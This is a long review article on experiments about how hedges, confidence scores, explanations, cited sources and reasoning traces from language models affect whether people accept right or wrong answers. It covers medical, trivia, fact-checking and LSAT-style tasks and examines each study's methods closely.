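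Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the tool's accuracy. If p is the share of right answers, adding a first-person hedge at random to an answer raises the chance of a correct decision only when

0.084(1 − p) > 0.030p,

which means that the tool must be right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough, since they come from small differences in an exploratory analysis. But they suggest that a tool that is right nine times in ten would do harm by hedging at random, and would need to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

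### Why the wording mattered

After the task, participants who had seen hedges said why they thought the tool had expressed uncertainty. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the tool's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). "I'm not sure" suggests that another source might know better, whereas "It's unclear" can describe the state of medical knowledge, in which case the tool's guess may still seem as good as any.

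The evidence that first-person wording works better is weaker than this explanation suggests. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedge, but first-person and impersonal hedges differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the tool, not in agreement or accuracy.

When people have little other information, how strongly a phrase expresses doubt greatly affects whether they rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those beginning "I'm completely sure it's". They also relied on 68% of answers beginning "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. In the medical experiment, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that opened with a hedge, probably because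 a fluent paragraph with citations followed the hedge.

Microsoft has since included first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with actual users. It also suggests the numerical wording "I am 60% confident that…", which Kim and colleagues did not test.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

A medical answer may combine a well-known fact with a doubtful one, but a hedge at the start applies to the whole answer. More detailed displays are meant to show which parts are uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares three levels of detail using a design adapted from the hedging experiment.

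The researchers recruited people from Prolific who had used language models and did not have a medical job. Nearly all were graduates. After exclusions, 192 people remained, 48 in each of four groups. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answers or use a Google search panel beside them. One group saw the answers with no display of uncertainty, and the other three saw the same answers, each with a different uncertainty display.

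For the whole-answer display, the researchers asked the model to state a percentage along with its answer. The interface showed the uncertainty as a red bar.

For the step-level display, the model divided its answer into a central claim and a list of arguments, each supporting or attacking the claim. It then stated an uncertainty for the claim and each argument, and the researchers adjusted these numbers with a published method. Participants saw an interactive diagram with the claim at the centre and the arguments connected to it.

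The word-level display used token probabilities. Where a word consisted of several tokens, the researchers averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and calculated

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability).

A drug name made up of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would have an uncertainty of 40%. Darker red behind a word meant greater uncertainty. Participants could point at a word to see its uncertainty percentage, and move a slider to hide the highlighting on less uncertain words.

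| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The word-level display significantly increased agreement with the AI. It raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points, so it made people more inclined to accept answers without helping them tell which were right. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, which leaves most of them unmarked. An answer with only a few red words may look mostly sound, even if the error is in an unmarked word. Some participants used the red words as a guide to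 what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The evidence for this increase is not strong. The researchers compared three displays with the plain answers on about a dozen outcomes, using the usual 0.05 significance threshold, so one or two such differences could have arisen by chance. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are also uncertain, because the figures in one of the paper's tables differ from those in its text by up to five points.

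The whole-answer and step-level displays left agreement almost unchanged but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. This might be an improvement, because people in every group were overconfident. But the whole-answer group also accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the group with no display. The paper found no significant effect of any display on how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

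### Why people checked less

The step-level display most clearly reduced verification. People opened links for an estimated 32% of answers, compared with 56% without a display, and ran web searches for 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI's answer. Twelve people in this group reported not checking, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group.

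Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside sources. A set of arguments for and against a claim looks like the result of an investigation, and one participant skipped checking because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important. But the arguments and their scores came from the same model as the answer, so if the answer about a disease was wrong, the supporting arguments could be wrong too.

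People who saw the step-level display checked less often but more selectively. They searched the web after about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while the plain and word-level groups showed no significant difference between wrong and right answers. The step-level display may therefore have saved some unnecessary searches. Accuracy was about the same as without it, so there is no evidence that the reduced checking did harm on these questions.

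The questions may have been too hard for checking to help much. One participant said they had checked carefully and felt very confident, but they got half the questions wrong. In the earlier hedging experiment, by contrast, people without AI reached 74% accuracy by searching for themselves. A display that prompts more checking helps only if people can find and understand the evidence.

The group shown plain answers was also fairly sceptical, accepting about 52% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the hedging experiment. The researchers suggest that public awareness of AI errors has grown, but the later participants were also better educated and saw answers from a different system.

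### Detail, scoring method and picture

The experiment varied more than the level of detail. The model generated the whole-answer and step-level scores when prompted, while the word-level scores were token probabilities. The display format also varied between a bar, a diagram and shaded text. Any of these differences could have affected what people did.

The researchers defend this choice by saying that each level needs its own method in practice, and that using one method and one picture for all three would have made some displays unrealistic. That is a fair defence if the aim is to compare three designs a company might use, but it does not support the broader conclusion that finer detail causes people to agree more or check less. For instance, the step-level diagram also reorganised the answer into a debate, which might have discouraged checking even without any numbers.

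A cleaner comparison could base all three displays on the word-level probabilities, averaging them over each step and over the whole answer, and use the same red shading for each. Differences in behaviour would then be easier to attribute to the level of detail. The researchers chose stated uncertainty over combined word probabilities for the step-level display because their pilot studies suggested that users found it easier to interpret.

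All three displays also depended on scores that often showed too much confidence in wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues checked by hand that the displays did not obviously contradict one another, but they did not select answers whose scores were good guides to accuracy, because they wanted to show people the kind of uncertainty information that current systems produce. Some participants noticed that certainty did not always match quality. A small red bar beside a wrong answer gives people a reason to accept it, so the lack of improvement in accuracy is weak evidence of what people could do with better scores. In the car experiment, where low confidence usually coincided with the error, colour did improve people's choices.

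### What models know and what people think they know

A model's ordinary answers may not convey its internal confidence, even when that confidence is a useful guide. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information does not reach readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers with short explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions.

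The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' confidence, taken from token probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between people and the model in expected calibration error, which is

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |confidence_m − accuracy_m|.

The estimates are grouped into bands by confidence, n_m is the number in band m, and N is the total. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of ten answers and gets six right, and is 50% confident in each of ten others and gets five right. The error is 0.30 in the first band and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.15.

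People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time. People would probably have looked less overconfident with an ordinary mix of questions.

The discrimination gap is less affected by this problem because it concerns whether people gave higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

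Longer explanations widened the gap. In a second set of experiments, the models wrote long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence. With GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

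Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence warrants. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

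The second set of experiments also varied the wording, from "I am not sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each level. The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, with one threshold between low and medium and another between medium and high.

They did this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. Among these, the calibration and discrimination gaps were both smaller than with ordinary explanations. In a UC Irvine (2025) announcement, Steyvers said that such tools could learn to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The experiment simulated this with existing ratings, and no participant used a system whose hedges followed its confidence from one question to the next, so it cannot show whether people would learn to use such hedges or start to ignore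 them.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people who had no better one. In the hedging experiment, participants could search the web, which probably explains why even random hedges improved accuracy there.

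A later experiment compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges that a real system could produce. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves or step in. Most could not see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message.

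| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Added description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. People detected errors about as well as a group that could see the board. For the last version, the researchers separately asked the model to divide its confidence among the available pieces, and placed hedges where it had spread that confidence widely. This version was significantly worse than the third at helping people separate right moves from wrong ones, and no better than the description alone.

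The model's uncertainty poorly predicted which moves were wrong. The researchers hedged 42 moves because of it, and 29 of those (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. People accepted 49% of the correct moves that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% of the same moves without the hedge. Participants could not look anything up, so a misplaced hedge led them to reject good moves.

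People who see hedges on some answers may trust the unhedged ones more. When the model's uncertainty missed an error, people accepted the wrong move 62% of the time, compared with 56% in the group that saw descriptions without hedges. That difference is small and could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the medical experiment, where the group shown impersonal hedges accepted more of the correct unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge.

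### Explaining why the model is uncertain

People cannot tell from a hedge what to check. When a hedge came without a reason, some of Kim and colleagues' participants supplied their own. Most thought the tool could not answer the question, and five took the hedge as advice to check the answer. A few thought it was there to avoid legal liability, to make the tool seem more human, or to comply with a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to doubt that particular answer.

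Mei and colleagues began their work on U-Lens by asking 12 regular users of language models to mark doubtful passages in long answers and say what they would do about them. Participants wanted to look up specific dates or names and to ask the model what vague sentences meant, but they were willing to leave minor doubts unresolved. A confidence score would not distinguish between these kinds of doubt, but a reason for the doubt could help users choose what to do.

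The main experiment compared U-Lens, which gives reasons and suggests next steps for doubtful passages, with plain labels showing low, medium or high support for each sentence. Both versions used the same method to estimate how well supported the text was, so better estimates do not explain why the 18 participants checked more efficiently with U-Lens. Participants had to prepare a text for a teammate and could make only a limited number of checks, so their choice of what to check mattered. But U-Lens also ranked the doubtful passages and marked smaller pieces of text, so the experiment cannot show how much the reasons contributed.

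The reasons U-Lens gives for uncertainty may also be wrong. It estimates uncertainty from signals recorded while the model generates the text, then builds an explanation around the estimate. This post-hoc explanation may not identify what made the model uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have: it can reflect the model's computation, make sense to readers, and help them reach their goal. An explanation that makes sense without reflecting the computation can give people unjustified confidence in the output.

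When an answer to a medical question expresses uncertainty, a useful reason to give might be that two cited sources list different doses. The reader can open both and compare them, even if the disagreement is not what lowered the model's confidence. A reason such as "this topic is complex" gives the reader nothing to check. It also makes the answer longer, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, added length alone made people more confident in an answer.

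## Explanations and sources in answers to factual questions

Chatbots usually follow an answer with a few sentences of explanation, and often with links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They found that explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

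The explanations supported an answer but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it. In the study's interviews, however, nine of 16 people regarded ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers.

### How the experiment worked

Those 16 people first answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and people submitted the wrong answer in nine of them. They then tried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose more often than it fell. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

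The researchers ran the preregistered main experiment in August 2024 with 308 participants from Prolific. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers drew the questions from children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

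Each question came with a prewritten response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The response could be right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web and never told them which answers were right.

To produce the explanations, the researchers gave ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All led to real, relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate.

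| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct judgements overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| **Rated quality of justification (1 to 7)** | | | | |
| Right answers | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Wrong answers | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
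| **Wanted to ask a follow-up question** | | | | |
| Right answers | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

With no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions chosen tended to have wrong answers that sounded more plausible. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

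Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. The smaller rise alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.15 in a simple test). But people rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so they evidently could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Explanations also made people much less interested in asking further questions, even when the answer was wrong.

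Sources moved the two acceptance rates in opposite directions, a significant difference (p = 0.002). With sources, people also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers but only about 11 seconds longer on right ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still accepted its answer 63% of the time. They answered correctly the other 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the links closed and 20% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

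Because people rarely clicked the links, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the sources may have helped mainly because the linked sites seemed credible. Credibility alone cannot explain the whole result, because it should also have made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Sources could have that effect in a product with worse links. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links might make an answer look more trustworthy, and faulty links did not lower trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

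### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them in Brazil. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas as another.

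People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they accepted about 73%. Consistent explanations thus raised acceptance of wrong answers by about ten points and contradictory ones lowered it slightly, which is why the average effect of explanations was modest.

The contradictions served as unintended warnings. ChatGPT had to defend a false answer, and some of the facts it produced were true and supported the opposite answer. Because the conflict appeared within a single paragraph, a careful reader could notice it without knowing anything about Brazil, whereas most errors can be caught only with outside knowledge or a search.

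The evidence for this effect comes from only three questions, and the researchers did not choose at random which explanations would contain a contradiction, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Most people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. A model that made the same mistakes in more coherent prose would give readers fewer chances to notice them. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions, but they did not test it.

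A correct answer can also come with contradictory reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) inserted flaws into the reasoning shown with answers to simple factual questions. In their example, the chatbot correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Each of the 68 participants saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed. The reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither.

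People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. If the other questions followed the pattern of the Miami example, people who rejected an answer because of its reasoning rejected a correct one. One participant wrote that the answer seemed more correct than the reasoning, which "made me more wary". A contradiction is a useful warning only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with correct ones, as it did in Kim and colleagues' materials.

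Stated certainty affected acceptance at least as much as the flaw in the reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers whose reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 91% of those whose reasoning had no such sentence and 84% of those whose reasoning ended with an expression of doubt. These sentences appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so they did not indicate its quality. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference. Every participant had access to some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without it.

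### Passages and explanations for checking claims

Researchers have also compared explanations with the text of the sources, shown directly so that participants didn't have to open links. In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs.

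People spent one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. Overall accuracy was 74% for those who read the explanation, 73% for those who read the paragraphs, and 59% for those who saw only the claim. But accuracy with the explanation depended on whether its verdict was right. When it was, readers of the explanation were correct 87% of the time, compared with 79% for readers of the paragraphs. When it was wrong, they were correct 35% of the time, compared with 54% for readers of the paragraphs. In about 41% of the cases where people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, they said they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

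People who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs took slightly longer than those who saw only the paragraphs, and were right on 43% of the claims that the explanation got wrong. This score was lower than that of the paragraphs-only group, but with only 16 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. Still, wrong explanations influenced people even when the evidence was on the screen.

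In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency ran a larger comparison. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the extracted detail, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

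| | Full article | Three passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Details accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right details accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong details accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows follow from the overall accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of errors. Passages and explanations both saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. But people with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong details as people with passages, and the paper reports that they were significantly worse at detecting errors. However, people with passages rejected more correct details than people with the full article.

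The explanations reduced accuracy most when people had to combine information from several parts of the article to check a detail, such as a main finding or a list of threats. For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis.

The instructions to participants probably increased their reliance on the explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. Explanations from a model told to look for errors might have misled fewer people.

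### Adding a verdict to the evidence

The explanation in that study combined a summary of the evidence with an opinion on the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments at Google DeepMind that separated these elements. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They could do their own research online, and most groups also had an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate.

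Each group of about 72 people saw a different selection of this material. The main analysis covers 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence, measured by how often its repeated attempts agreed. The assistant labelled about 60% of them correctly. The table shows the share of correct judgements in three of the groups.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
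| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is an estimate from the other two in its row. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall (p = 0.023). They helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and labels helped more when the assistant was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong. A label with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even without reasoning. A label alone also lowered accuracy on sentences the assistant got wrong, but not significantly.

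Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so the benefit came from having the relevant passage already picked out. Choosing the passage also gives the assistant some influence over the reader, since it can leave out one that contradicts its answer. In these experiments, the quotations were at least copied word for word from the linked pages.

Some of these results changed as participants gained experience. In a later round, with about 470 people per group drawn from the same pool, people without help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly. Quotations no longer improved accuracy, and people who saw everything, including the confidence score, did significantly worse, at 70.0%. In a separate test, a bonus that could double people's hourly pay did not reduce overreliance on the reasoning and labels.

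### Evidence and argument

The experiments differ usefully in whether they gave users material to judge for themselves or material that argued for the answer. Readers can decide whether an encyclopedia passage supports a claim, but when they have only an explanation, they can judge only how convincing it sounds. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the explanations for both scored almost exactly the same.

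Irons and colleagues relate this to research on automation in other fields. Automating the collection of information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them less likely to notice mistakes. By that account, retrieving passages automates the collection, and giving an explanation that ends in a verdict also automates the decision.

An explanation can also serve as evidence if it contains material that lets users reach a conclusion without accepting the system's own. The explanation about Brazil argued for a wrong answer, but it included two population figures that a reader could divide to check that answer. A list of links that nobody opens adds little beyond the impression that evidence exists.

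Citations can also point to a data analysis instead of a web page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments with a chatbot that made claims about a dataset, with citations that opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, the citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. People also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with the program code. The code contained much the same information, but the window was probably easier to understand.

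Easily accessible evidence may also limit the harm that explanations do. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents with one click in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Whether or not the system was right, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed.

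Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, reports in a later thesis that the explanations did not increase overreliance in this experiment. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%. The results may differ because of how convenient the documents were, or because people could choose "do more research", which let them act on a doubt without having to know the right answer.

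### When explanations help

One argument for explanations is that they save time. Irons and colleagues' participants needed about 25 seconds per judgement with an explanation and 46 with the full article, and Si and colleagues found a larger saving. But the saving depends on what people would otherwise do. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, every form of help made people slower because it added reading to their own research.

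Explanations also reach users who would never open a source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references to see a preview and clicked on about 12%. The rates for the other chatbots were lower. For many users, then, an answer with links but no explanation works like an answer with neither. To help more people notice the sources, Kim and colleagues suggest placing them above the explanation.

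The strongest reason to show explanations is that they help people accept right answers, and most answers from current tools are right. Based on the acceptance rates in Irons and colleagues' study, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Si and colleagues' figures give a threshold of about 70%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more correct judgements when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. These are rough estimates from experiments in which the AI was wrong much more often than a good product would be.

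People can judge more details correctly overall and still miss more errors, as with the persuasive display in the invented example of 100 answers. Suppose a tool extracts 100 details from a set of articles and 90 are right. At the rates estimated from Irons and colleagues' study, people shown explanations would judge about 92 correctly, missing six of the ten errors and wrongly rejecting two right details. People shown passages would judge about 84 correctly, missing two errors and wrongly rejecting 14 right details. For a dataset that doctors will rely on, catching four more errors may be worth rechecking 14 right details.

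## Full and summarised reasoning on logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested a full reasoning trace and a reasoning summary on logic problems. Both raised trust, but neither helped people choose more right answers. Displayed reasoning should have a good chance of helping with logic problems, because they contain everything needed to solve them and people can check the reasoning behind an answer without opening a source.

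### Three interfaces

The preregistered experiment, released in May 2026, had 559 US participants from Prolific. Each solved ten multiple-choice problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for US law schools. They had to send an AI model at least one message per problem and could send as many more as they liked.

In the answer-only group, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave only its final answer. In the summary group, GPT-5 gave a short summary of its reasoning and then the answer in the same message. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, whose reasoning streamed into the chat. When the reasoning finished, participants pressed a button to see the answer.

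The researchers had to select the problems carefully so that each model solved five of the ten, because current models do well on the LSAT. Ku (2026) reports in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that one model answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Ku also found that removing the reasoning phase lowered leading models' accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, so the reasoning improves the models' answers whether or not reading it helps people.

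Participants rated their confidence in each of their own answers and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The researchers promised a £0.40 bonus for an estimate that matched the actual score.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate (of 10) | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average confidence in own answers | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
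| Calibration bias | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The full-trace group scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Someone who copied every answer from the model would have scored about 5. The answer-only group scored more than a point above that, and the full-trace group about half a point above it.

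All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Their estimates were also almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

### Calibration bias and the Brier score

Calibration bias is a person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. It was 0.807 − 0.618 = 0.189 for the answer-only group and 0.811 − 0.546 = 0.265 for the full-trace group. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so the larger bias came almost entirely from the full-trace group's lower score. This does not match Fernandes and colleagues' statement that full traces inflated people's confidence in their own performance.

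The Brier score treats each confidence rating as a forecast and measures how far it was from the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone is 80% confident in all ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer adds 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups.

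For a person who gives the same confidence c every time and gets a share a right, the formula reduces to

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the square of the calibration bias, and the second depends only on the share of right answers. Using the group averages gives about 0.27 for answer only and 0.32 for the full trace. Most of the difference in Brier scores therefore also comes from the lower share of right answers.

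AUROC measures whether people were more confident when they were right, which neither of the other two measures shows directly. It was 0.59 with answers only, 0.56 with full traces and 0.59 with summaries. These values did not differ significantly, so reading the reasoning did not help people tell which of their answers were wrong.

### Predictions that failed

The researchers had preregistered five predictions. They expected full traces to improve scores, but full traces lowered them. They also expected displayed reasoning to improve people's judgement of their own performance, which it did not. The expected effects on workload and usability did not appear either.

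The remaining prediction was that traces would raise both trust and confidence. Trust rose, but people's confidence in their own answers did not rise significantly. People who saw full traces or summaries also reported less frustration (30 and 29 out of 100, respectively) than those who saw only answers (38).

### Why the full-trace group scored lower

The full-trace group also used a different model and had to press a button to see the answer, so the result does not establish that full traces impair performance. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the finding applies to an open-weight model that shows long reasoning.

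The two models can differ in other ways even when their scores match. They may have failed on different problems, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Participants could also question the model, and GPT-5 might have corrected more of its mistakes when challenged. Palod and colleagues also question whether the text that gpt-oss displays is its real trace.

The researchers argue that the button should have helped, because it gave people time to think before seeing the answer. If so, full traces would do more harm than the experiment measured. But a trace covers several options before reaching an answer, and a reader might settle on one that the model later rejected. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

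Participants' own accounts give some support to the idea that long traces discourage independent thinking. In the full-trace group, 36% mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28% in the summary group. Fewer participants worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's when shown full traces (21%) than when shown summaries (29%). Both differences could be due to chance (p is about 0.10 and 0.08 in simple tests). Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

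The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret, since both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. The summary group scored 0.07 points lower. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. Trust was 0.22 points higher with summaries, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

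Even this comparison is flawed, because only the groups that saw reasoning rated, after each problem, how useful it was, whether it matched the answer and how confident they were in the model. Answering those questions ten times may have affected their trust. It also probably explains part of the difference in average completion time, which was 59 minutes with summaries and 43 with answers only.

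### Pleasant reading mistaken for understanding

Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimation to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people treat this ease as a sign that they understand. Someone who reads a smooth, well-organised argument may therefore feel that they have worked through the problem when they have only followed the text. One participant wrote that the chatbot "guided me step by step" and that this increased their confidence. The account also fits the effect of longer explanations on confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

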